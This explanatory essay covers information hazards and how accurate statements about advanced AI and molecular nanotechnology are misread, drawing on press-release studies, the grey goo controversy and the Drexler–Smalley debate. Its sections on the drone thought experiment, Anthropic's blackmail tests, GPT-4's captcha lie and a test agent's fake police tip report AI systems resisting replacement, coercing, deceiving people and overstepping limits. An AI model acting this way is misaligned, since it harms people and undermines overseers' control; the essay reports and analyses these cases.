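# Information hazards in communicating about advanced AI and nanotechnology

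## What an information hazard is and which technologies are meant

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Examples include a published recipe for a weapon and a film review that gives away the ending, though people who study dangerous technologies mostly use the term for large-scale harm. Two of those technologies are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making products with nanoscale machines that would join molecules with atomic precision. Researchers, companies and campaigners describe both in public. Even an accurate description can leave some listeners with a false idea of what the technology is, how close it is or what it could do, and they may then act on that idea.

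In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. For example, a patient wrongly told that a cancer-causing drug is safe may take it. He also set aside commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm they cause does not come from anyone learning a truth.

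The term can apply even if no harm has occurred. In a post on the concept, the research organisation Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The organisation advises against applying the term to whole fields, such as all of biology, without a specific harm in mind. It also corrects the common mistake of using the term only for knowledge that harms the person who has it. In the most important cases, the harm falls on other people.

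Nobody can check a forecast about a future technology when it is published, so calling one "true" has to mean that it accurately reflects the evidence and uncertainty of its time. A statement that experts disagree about whether a machine is possible can be accurate in this sense even if an engineer builds the machine twenty years later.

### Bostrom's types of hazard

Bostrom classified information hazards both by the form in which the information is communicated and by the kind of harm it can cause. A single statement can fall into several categories.

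A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. Rivals also learn from a successful test that the effort can succeed.

An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already published. A person who wants to do harm must search through many options, and a prominent public debate about defending against viruses shortens that search by drawing attention to viruses. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

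Signaling hazards come from what a statement reveals about the speaker. For example, some subjects attract cranks, and able researchers may avoid them for fear of looking like cranks themselves, leaving important questions unstudied. Evocation hazards come from how something is described. A vivid description of an event can trigger mental processes that a dry account would not.

Bostrom's second classification places ideological hazard under risks of irrationality and error, and this is the type that accounts for misunderstanding. He describes it as information leading a person in a bad direction by interacting with "false beliefs or incomplete knowledge". In his example, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he must do whatever it commands. Bob doesn't know that the scripture commands people to drink sea water. If someone tells him, he learns a truth about the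 book, drinks the water and is harmed.

Bob heard correctly and is right about what the scripture contains. His error comes from a belief he already held. A misreading, meaning a false belief that someone forms from an accurate statement, can therefore occur even when the listener is careful and the sentence is well worded. The speaker's only mistake may be failing to foresee what the listener already believed.

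Bostrom's definition leaves out false information, so when a listener misreads a statement and repeats the misreading, the repeated version falls outside it. Much of the damage may come from these second-hand versions. The original statement still fits the definition because it created the risk, but the person who made it has little control over how others repeat it.

### Misuse and misreading

Bostrom distinguished ideological hazards from instrumental ones, and the difference matters a good deal for what a speaker should do. Better understanding makes a listener more dangerous in cases of misuse, where the listener understands the information correctly and uses it to cause harm, but safer in cases of misreading, where the listener acts on a misunderstanding, often with good intentions.

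The two dangers can therefore call for opposite remedies. The natural precaution against misuse is to give less detail by leaving out the sequence, the blueprint or the working code. To guard against misreading, it is more natural to add what the listener lacks, such as the odds, the obstacles or the difference between a laboratory result and a product. Bostrom observed that in some cases of ideological hazard the danger comes from partial information, and that the best response may then be to provide more.

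However, context and detail are sometimes the same thing. Ben Snodin (2022) gives an example in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, written for the effective altruism (EA) community, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. Researchers would map the technical routes to advanced nanotechnology to work out how far off it is. Publishing the map might calm a reader who thinks the technology is imminent, but it might also help someone who wants to build it sooner. Snodin offers no general rule for such cases and notes that keeping the findings private also has drawbacks, because researchers in this area learn a lot from talking to the people who want to speed up the technology.

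One event can also involve both a false belief and a correct use of science. Bostrom recounts that many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project did so because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Their fear was reasonable given the information they had, but it turned out to be unfounded. Their physics was sound, and the bomb worked. Less technical detail would have hindered them, and better knowledge of the German programme might have too.

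### Molecular manufacturing

The idea goes back to a short paper by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, *Molecular engineering* (1981), which argued that the ability to design proteins would open a path to molecular machinery, and that such machinery could position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. In a 2015 review of the risks, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used the roughly equivalent term "atomically precise manufacturing" for a technology that would assemble full-sized objects from data files, using very small parts and common raw materials. Drexler told the foundation that the phrase "atom by atom", often used in popular accounts, is technically inaccurate, and that the proposal does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object.

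Drexler's later book *Nanosystems* estimated how fast the proposed devices could work. Each would perform more than a million assembly operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Production systems could double their own capital stock in about the same time, which explains much of the concern. A factory that can quickly make more factories could start from a very small base and turn out weapons cheaply and in quantity. Drexler and others have ranked that danger well above grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world.

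The "nanotechnology" now on sale has little in common with atomically precise manufacturing beyond the name and the length scale. A nanomaterial has at least one external dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). *The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024), a report published by the British government, examined such materials in cosmetics, toys, textiles and protective equipment. The safety question for these materials is how contact with them affects people. Open Philanthropy explains that carbon nanotubes and similar products fall outside atomically precise manufacturing because nobody can use them to manufacture large structures according to a program.

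Whether molecular manufacturing is possible remains in dispute. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction, while Britain's Royal Society reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Snodin notes that the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins, is a natural example of the basic principle. The ribosome does not show that a fast, cheap and versatile factory could work on the same principle. Snodin guessed that the chance of this stronger version being possible was between 5% and 25%, but warned that the figure was unstable.

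Experiments in 2026 give a sense of how far current work is from advanced nanotechnology. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies built small carbon patterns on silicon by mechanical means. They stood tall molecules on one silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and held a flat silicon chip above them. They then moved the chip towards a chosen molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon pair bonded to the chip and stayed there when they drew it back. They placed nine pairs in an X, 18 atoms in all, at four degrees above absolute zero.

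Placing a single pair on a prepared site worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. That rate is impressive for this kind of chemistry but far too low for manufacturing, since a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If errors are independent and uncorrected, nine placements in a row would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand.

Reliability can improve, however. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), from the same company, redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms from a surface, chiefly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new version succeeded in all 163 recorded attempts, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026), a news item for hobbyist engineers, reasonably described the carbon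 work as a step closer to advanced nanotechnology but not yet the leap to molecular assemblers.

### Advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, together with the present systems that come closest to doing so. Some writers prefer to define it by its effect rather than its ability. Snodin, for example, uses Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet the first definition but not the second if cost or law limited its use, so that it changed the economy only slowly.

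Bostrom listed both AI and molecular nanotechnology as development hazards, his term for the risk that progress in a field of knowledge gives people capabilities with bad consequences. He thought the danger of AI came mainly from the program's intelligence and much less from any machinery attached to it. A sufficiently capable system that could only exchange text with its keepers might still persuade them to give it more power.

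Of the two technologies, only advanced AI already partly exists. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems can often complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Members of the public who hear a claim about AI can at least try a current system, but there is no molecular manufacturing system for them to try.

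Progress in AI may also speed up the development of molecular manufacturing. In 2022 Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4% to 5%, and more than half of that came from scenarios in which transformative AI arrived first. For those scenarios, Snodin used a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a figure that predates the AI progress of the past four years.

### From statement to harm

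An accurate statement can lead to harm if it is misread. Someone makes the statement, a listener interprets it, forms a belief about the world, and acts on that belief, and the action does damage.

News coverage of an experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States can illustrate the sequence. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) is a fair enough headline, but the details are more modest. According to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, from the French-language news site Techno-Science, the AI guided a microscope tip that pushed 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb pattern on copper. This took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours, and an operator sometimes had to restore the tip.

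A reader who knows nanotechnology from fiction and sees only the headline could plausibly take it to mean that an AI can make goods out of atoms, conclude that self-directed molecular factories have arrived, and campaign to close the laboratory. If the campaign succeeded, useful and harmless research would stop.

Someone can misunderstand the words, as the imaginary campaigner did, or understand them correctly but draw a false conclusion, as Bob did. Clearer wording might have helped the campaigner, but it would not have helped Bob.

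Most chains stop at an early step. Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in ten takes the wrong meaning, one in ten of those believes it, one in a hundred of the believers acts on it, and one in a hundred of those actions does serious damage. Each reader then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious damage, but an audience of ten million would still produce about ten damaging acts. How much this matters depends on the harm, because one person can carry out a violent attack, while a field usually loses its funding only when many people, or a few powerful ones, share the same false belief.

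Each link also needs its own evidence. A survey can show that people misunderstand a technology even if none of them would act on the misunderstanding. An attacker who cites a published warning may not have been misled by it, since they may have understood it correctly or already held the same beliefs.

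## How accurate statements come to be misread

Most people learn about a new technology from someone other than the researcher. A press officer summarises the paper, a journalist rewrites the summary, an editor writes the headline, and some readers see only the headline. Each writer shortens the statement and often cuts its qualifications, such as the condition it depends on, its probability, the date it refers to, or the fact that the event happened only in a test.

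Snodin estimated a 4% to 5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, and the estimate rested largely on AI arriving first. Suppose a press officer wrote that advanced nanotechnology "could arrive by 2040, helped by AI". The sentence is true but omits the probability. An editor might shorten it to "AI could bring molecular factories", which also omits the date, and a reader might then conclude that AI companies are building such factories now. Neither the press officer nor the editor would have lied, because "could" is correct for both a 5% chance and a 95% chance.

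Someone who believes an exaggerated headline usually hasn't misread it, strictly speaking, because the headline was already distorted. Many headlines are harder to classify because they are literally true but so short that readers have to guess the rest.

### Press releases and health news

Researchers have measured these distortions most carefully in health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the journal articles behind them. It counted anything that went further than the journal article as exaggeration.

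Researchers compared press releases with the articles they described, looking for advice that was more direct than the article's, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. For example, an article might report that wine drinking is associated with cancer, and the press release might state that wine increases the risk. Among the press releases relevant to each comparison, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% the causal claim and 36% the relevance to humans.

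News stories tended to follow the press release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The table gives the share of news stories in each study that went further than the journal article.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated press release | 2011, other press releases | 2014–15, exaggerated press release | 2014–15, other press releases |
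|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and non-human studies held up well, but the result for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect the measure of advice was flawed, because it would count a journalist as exaggerating for adding a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate.

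Neither study can prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because press officers and journalists might both be exaggerating in response to something in the journal article. Still, the pattern does not fit well with the common complaint that reporters distort careful science. Sumner and colleagues point out that scientists normally approve their universities' press releases, and assign most of the responsibility to the scientific authors, who are under growing pressure to promote themselves.

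*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of whether more careful press releases would help. The researchers randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine British press offices to receive suggested changes, which the offices were free to refuse. Some suggestions matched the strength of the headline and main claim to the evidence, and others added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A control group received only a trivial change of wording.

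The suggestions had a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had set out to correct the claims and 52% when they had not. Many control press releases were already cautious, which made a difference harder to detect. When the researchers compared press releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison was not randomised.

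The trial's results on caveats were less encouraging. Of the news stories based on press releases with an explicit caveat about cause and effect, only 20% included one. No stories included such a caveat when the press release lacked one, so putting one there seems necessary but far from sufficient.

Caution did not reduce publicity in the trial, where 55% of press releases received coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims. The two British observational studies also found that exaggeration did not make coverage significantly more likely. But in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues summarise, exaggerated press releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

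These studies covered health research, where a press release can be compared with a peer-reviewed article. An AI company often announces a finding in its own report, which serves as both the scientific paper and the press release, so outsiders have no earlier, more cautious version to check it against.

### The drone thought experiment

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the society's account of the event, reports that he described an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication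 tower the operator used to control it. Hamilton's point was that nobody should discuss autonomous weapons without discussing ethics.

None of this had happened, even in simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction, which PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes. Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and described the story as a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

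By then the story had spread widely. Channel 4 News collected early headlines, including one from Vice about a drone that "Kills" its operator in a "USAF Simulated Test". Other outlets changed more than that:

- TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* left the simulation out of the headline, though the article mentioned it.
- The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone 'Killed' Human Operator During Simulation Test* turned one colonel's talk into a warning from the Air Force to its military units.
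- Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* wrote of "several simulations", although it also reported the denial.

The most important mistake was Hamilton's, although people often cite the episode as an example of press sensationalism. The society's account quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and the reporters who wrote of a simulated test repeated him accurately. His statement was false as spoken, so the case does not quite fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. The warning behind it was reasonable, since a system that earns points only for destroying targets can earn more by removing whoever stops it.

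Specialists were sceptical from the start. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop, in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, that he had assumed Hamilton meant people around a table working through a "what if" scenario. Paul Scharre, who has written books on military AI, explained that systems trained by reward often exploit loopholes but rarely turn on their controller through some higher understanding. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before losing. Newspaper readers without this background had little reason to doubt Hamilton.

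The corrections came within days, but Shanahan thought they were too late to undo the damage. People who already distrusted the military's use of AI could reply that the story might have been true. That distrust had made the story convincing, and it remained after the retraction took away the evidence.

### The blackmail tests

The second case began with a much more careful statement. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In one group of tests, the company had the model act as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it access to the firm's emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The company also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

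The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading by email, when it had them. Elsewhere the card describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit".

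The 84% figure and the word "rare" are compatible because they describe different things. The figure is the probability of blackmail in this particular situation, while "rare" describes how often the model behaves this way across all the situations the company tested. If one working session in ten million created a similar dilemma, and the model responded as it did in the test, blackmail would occur in fewer than one session in ten million. A reader who hears only "84%" cannot adjust for how seldom the situation arises.

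PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline but left out the situation it depended on. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* made the target the company's real staff instead of a fictional engineer. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* is accurate, since the test did show an ability, but readers can easily take it to mean that the model habitually deceives and blackmails people.

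The articles were often more accurate than their headlines. Ynetnews explained the fictional firm and the two options. Quartz quoted Anthropic's explanation of the restricted choice, and Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". In these examples, most of the lost context was in the article but missing from the headline. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, complained that many people had received the finding "wildly out of context" and thought the behaviour was common.

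In June 2025 Anthropic published a longer report on tests of 16 models from several developers. In one blackmail test, it gave every model the goal of serving American interests. The model worked at a fictional company that was moving away from that goal and planned to replace it with another model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs. No model chose blackmail in a control version with no conflict of goals and no threat of replacement. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

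A year later, Thubron (2026) again reported the same figure without its context in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, writing that Claude had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of "scenarios". The figure came from 100 runs of one scenario, which the researchers had repeatedly adjusted to make harmful behaviour more likely.

Readers still had some reason to worry. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and several did so without any assigned goal. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high. The headlines mainly misled readers about how common the behaviour was and whether the victim was a real person.

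### Warnings heard as reassurance or fiction

People can also take a warning too lightly, and correcting an exaggerated story can encourage this. In his correction, Hamilton called the drone's behaviour a "plausible outcome" that the Air Force did not need an experiment to foresee. PC Gamer introduced the correction by remarking that some things are "too dystopian to be true". A reader could easily conclude that because the incident did not happen, it could not happen, which is close to the opposite of what Hamilton meant.

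The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department's ability to develop and use AI safely. He is partly right, since an organisation that imagines failures in advance is better placed to prevent them. But Hamilton's story contains no solution that would justify more confidence. The obvious remedy was to take points from the drone for killing the operator, and the drone then found another way to stop the orders.

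The words "only a test" can also lead a reader to assume that nobody outside the company was involved. This is the opposite of the mistake in the blackmail case, where a reader who missed the word "test" would imagine a victim who did not exist. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip about a murder case to a real American police department during testing (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). The company's AI agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

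The blackmail tests also produced evidence against the idea that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved because it recognised a test. When Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was being tested, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic cautioned, however, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reaches a decision.

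Criticism of the research can be misread in the same way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with the flawed research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper criticizes the studies' methods and the press fanfare around them, but states that scheming may be possible or even likely in future models. Someone who remembers only the comparison could take it as proof that there is nothing to worry about.

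Risks are easier to dismiss when people associate them with science fiction. *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, objects to a popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI. The figure came from a survey of just 162 researchers, which many readers never learned. The post also calls extinction unlikely and says that film-like stories distract people from present harms. The small sample makes the survey weak evidence of a high risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

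### Names, terms and the charge of marketing

Speakers' word choices contribute to these errors. In the heading above Hamilton's story, Robinson and Bridgewater asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. Readers therefore had a film plot in mind before they read about the talk. "Grey goo" is an equally vivid name from nanotechnology. Such names help a warning spread because they are memorable, but people can remember the image without the argument.

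"Blackmail" accurately describes what the model wrote, and a blander phrase such as "coercive output" would hide what happened. But the word also suggests a criminal with settled intentions, and the test did not establish that the model had such intentions.

Readers can misunderstand technical terms that are left undefined. In the system card, a "rollout" is a single run of the model through a scenario, but in business English it is a product launch, so a headline about blackmail in "84% of rollouts" could confuse or mislead. "Simulation" can mean a computer program or a discussion among officers, and "nanotechnology" has covered both molecular factories and sunscreen ingredients. A short definition would prevent some of these errors, provided it is in the sentence journalists are likely to quote.

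Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that companies publicise frightening results because fear makes their products look powerful. Its main example is a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker from the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

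The transcripts show that GPT-4 acted less independently than Harari's version suggests. The researchers told it to hire a person, gave it an account and a false name, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of the task when it lost track. GPT-4 made up the lie about poor eyesight itself. Harari's version closely followed OpenAI's system card, which had left out the prompts and the human help before any journalist was involved.

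This shows that a company published a misleadingly incomplete account, but not why. The essay offers its explanation as a guess. It also needed a correction, because the first version misdescribed how humans had guided the model.

Anthropic says it publishes its tests to find risks before they appear in real use and to let other researchers study them. It released its code so that outsiders could repeat the experiments. *Why Anthropic's Claude AI tried to "blackmail" engineers?* (Divya, 2026) reports the company's view that the reality was far less dramatic than the headlines.

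A company can sincerely want to warn people and also benefit from the attention. Its omissions are better evidence of its motives than its own account of them. OpenAI's omission made GPT-4 look more capable than it was, which fits the charge that such warnings are marketing. Anthropic's card fits that charge less well, because it explained the two-option design in the same short section as the 84% figure. But the card was 120 pages long, and Anthropic could have foreseen which number would reach the headlines.

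Even a proven commercial motive would not make the results false. Most of the models Anthropic tested from other developers also resorted to blackmail, and anyone who suspects the company rigged the tests can run the published code.

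## How the grey goo warning affected nanotechnology

The drone and blackmail stories are too recent for anyone to know their lasting effect on AI research, but the grey goo warning is forty years old. Drexler, who wrote it, believes that people misread it and that this set back his field for about a decade. The bills, letters and criticism of the time support parts of his account well, but not others.

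### The worst case in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was a popular book about machines he called assemblers. An assembler would be about the size of a bacterium and would build things by joining individual molecules. It could also build another assembler, and swarms of them would work together on large objects. Drexler hoped they would cure nearly every disease and make space travel cheap.

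Drexler also called replicating assemblers a threat "to people and to life on Earth" in a chapter titled "Engines of Destruction", quoted in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about Drexler's later work, the worst case would require a machine that carried full instructions for copying itself, used living matter as raw material, moved around and had no built-in limits.

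In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had included such a frightening scenario because he worried that readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks. In the preface to a later edition of the book, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he recalled also explaining that sensibly designed assemblers would be harmless because they would need specially prepared materials. Such machines would stop working outside the factory that supplied those materials.

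By Drexler's account, science fiction, films and video games turned nanotechnology into bug-like "nanobots" that would inevitably run amok and eat the world. This was a misreading of Drexler's book, which described the danger as possible rather than inevitable and attributed it to only one kind of nanoscale machine.

Some of the fear, however, came from readers who correctly understood from the book that replicators might endanger life. In *No gooey nonsense* (2008), a comment on a journal article, Drexler objected to the claim that he had "hinted" at grey goo scenarios, which he called popular fantasies that grew out of "a few quite different statements". That is hard to reconcile with his 2004 article, where he wrote that he had deliberately sketched a worst case. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, also credits him with the image of destructive swarms of nearly indestructible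 artificial microbes.

Many of them had probably come across the idea before. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites writers from every decade since the 1910s who feared that self-replicating machines would get out of control. Drexler added a plausible mechanism and a memorable name.

### Bill Joy and *Prey*

The warning gained a prominent supporter in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. According to The Register (2000), his main concern was destructive self-replication. He thought these technologies were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because people would not need massive facilities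 to use them.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", under which researchers would give up work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy in a 1998 conversation, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer. Drexler also disagreed with Joy's remedy, having always argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential. People who accepted much the same danger could therefore disagree about whether research should continue, and anyone whose salary depended on that research had reason to dislike any discussion of the danger.

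Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes its makers, followed in 2002. Baum names the essay and the novel as notable examples of how darker ideas about nanotechnology had entered public consciousness, though he does not say how many people believed them.

### A word with two meanings

By then most people who worked in "nanotechnology" were not working on assemblers. Drexler had used the word for machines that build with atomic precision. Researchers who studied small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors found that their work attracted much more interest when they used it too. In 2001 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar programme that mostly funded this second kind of research.

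The relabelling brought in money, but it also tied these researchers to promises and fears unrelated to their work. A chemist who made coatings could not deliver machines that repair cells and was not going to release a swarm of replicators. The Foresight Institute writes that scientists did not want the public to expect medical miracles from them or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible.

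Drexler began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to reduce the confusion. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), an article on the history of the field, he complained that the leaders of the new funding coalition had first stretched the word to cover anything with nanoscale features and then tried to exclude his area. His complaint has some merit, because a 2003 House bill defined nanotechnology as science and engineering aimed at creating materials, devices and systems "at the atomic and molecular level", and a molecular factory fits that definition at least as well as nanoparticle sunscreen does.

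Some politicians still had the older meaning of nanotechnology in mind when they voted to fund it. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that was sympathetic to Drexler, quotes Representative Michael Burgess of Texas telling the House that the world was moving from miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication". The journal argued that Congress would never have spent billions on nanotechnology if it had expected only products such as stain-resistant trousers.

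### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The best-known opponent of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He was also a leading campaigner for the national research programme. In September 2001, Scientific American published his article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, about how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, and summarised his answer as "never".

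Smalley called his two main objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Several atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, and he argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too bulky to fit into the space around the reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters on 1 December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the atoms inside the molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without help. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

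Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water. Biology, he said, has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that if Drexler's machines did not use water, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler responded by describing a factory made up of computers, conveyors and positioning devices, with no enzymes or roaming nanobots. It would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction but argued that it would seldom be the right one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was "very, very short".

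*The New Atlantis* said the two men were talking past each other, which is fair. Drexler made the better argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design Drexler did not propose. Smalley's point about the short list was stronger. He made it in the final letter of the exchange, so Drexler had no chance to answer it there. Drexler's earlier letters had relied mainly on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, not on any experiment with his method.

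In 2026, Cowie and colleagues bonded carbon pairs to silicon by mechanical positioning, without an enzyme and at four degrees above absolute zero, where water is not liquid. Their 93% success rate counts against Smalley's claim that such precise chemistry needs something very like an enzyme in a liquid. But they demonstrated one reaction on one prepared surface, so his list may still be short.

Smalley also wrote about fear in his final letter to Drexler. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the 30 best. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Surveys are a much better guide to public opinion than thirty prize essays, but the essays show what troubled Smalley.

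Richard Smalley had also linked the scare to research funding. Drexler's open letter quotes him as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the national programme should go forward. This is good evidence that a leading scientist wanted to calm the public partly to protect research. His chemical arguments may still have been sincere, because someone who thinks a danger is impossible will naturally object when fear of it threatens useful work.

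### The study that Congress dropped

Congress was writing a law to fund nanotechnology while the two men argued. The House passed its version, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, on 7 May by 405 to 19, according to NIH's summary of H.R. 766. The text that the Committee on Science sent to the floor called for the National Academy of Sciences to complete a study of molecular manufacturing within three years. The Academy would identify the main technical barriers and try to reach a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, the Academy would also estimate when commercial production might be possible and recommend a research agenda.

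House and Senate negotiators then spent about two months on a compromise (Semiconductor Digest, 2003, *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature*). According to the official legislative history, the Senate passed the final text on 18 November and the House on 20 November. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law on 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. It no longer included the study of molecular manufacturing.

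| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | Manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale | Molecular self-assembly for the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale |
| Timetable and research agenda, if feasible | Required | Not mentioned |
| Self-replicating machines in the safety study | Included | Included |
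| Distribution of molecular manufacturing in the safety study | Included | Omitted |
| Deadline for the safety study | Six years | First review, due June 2005 |

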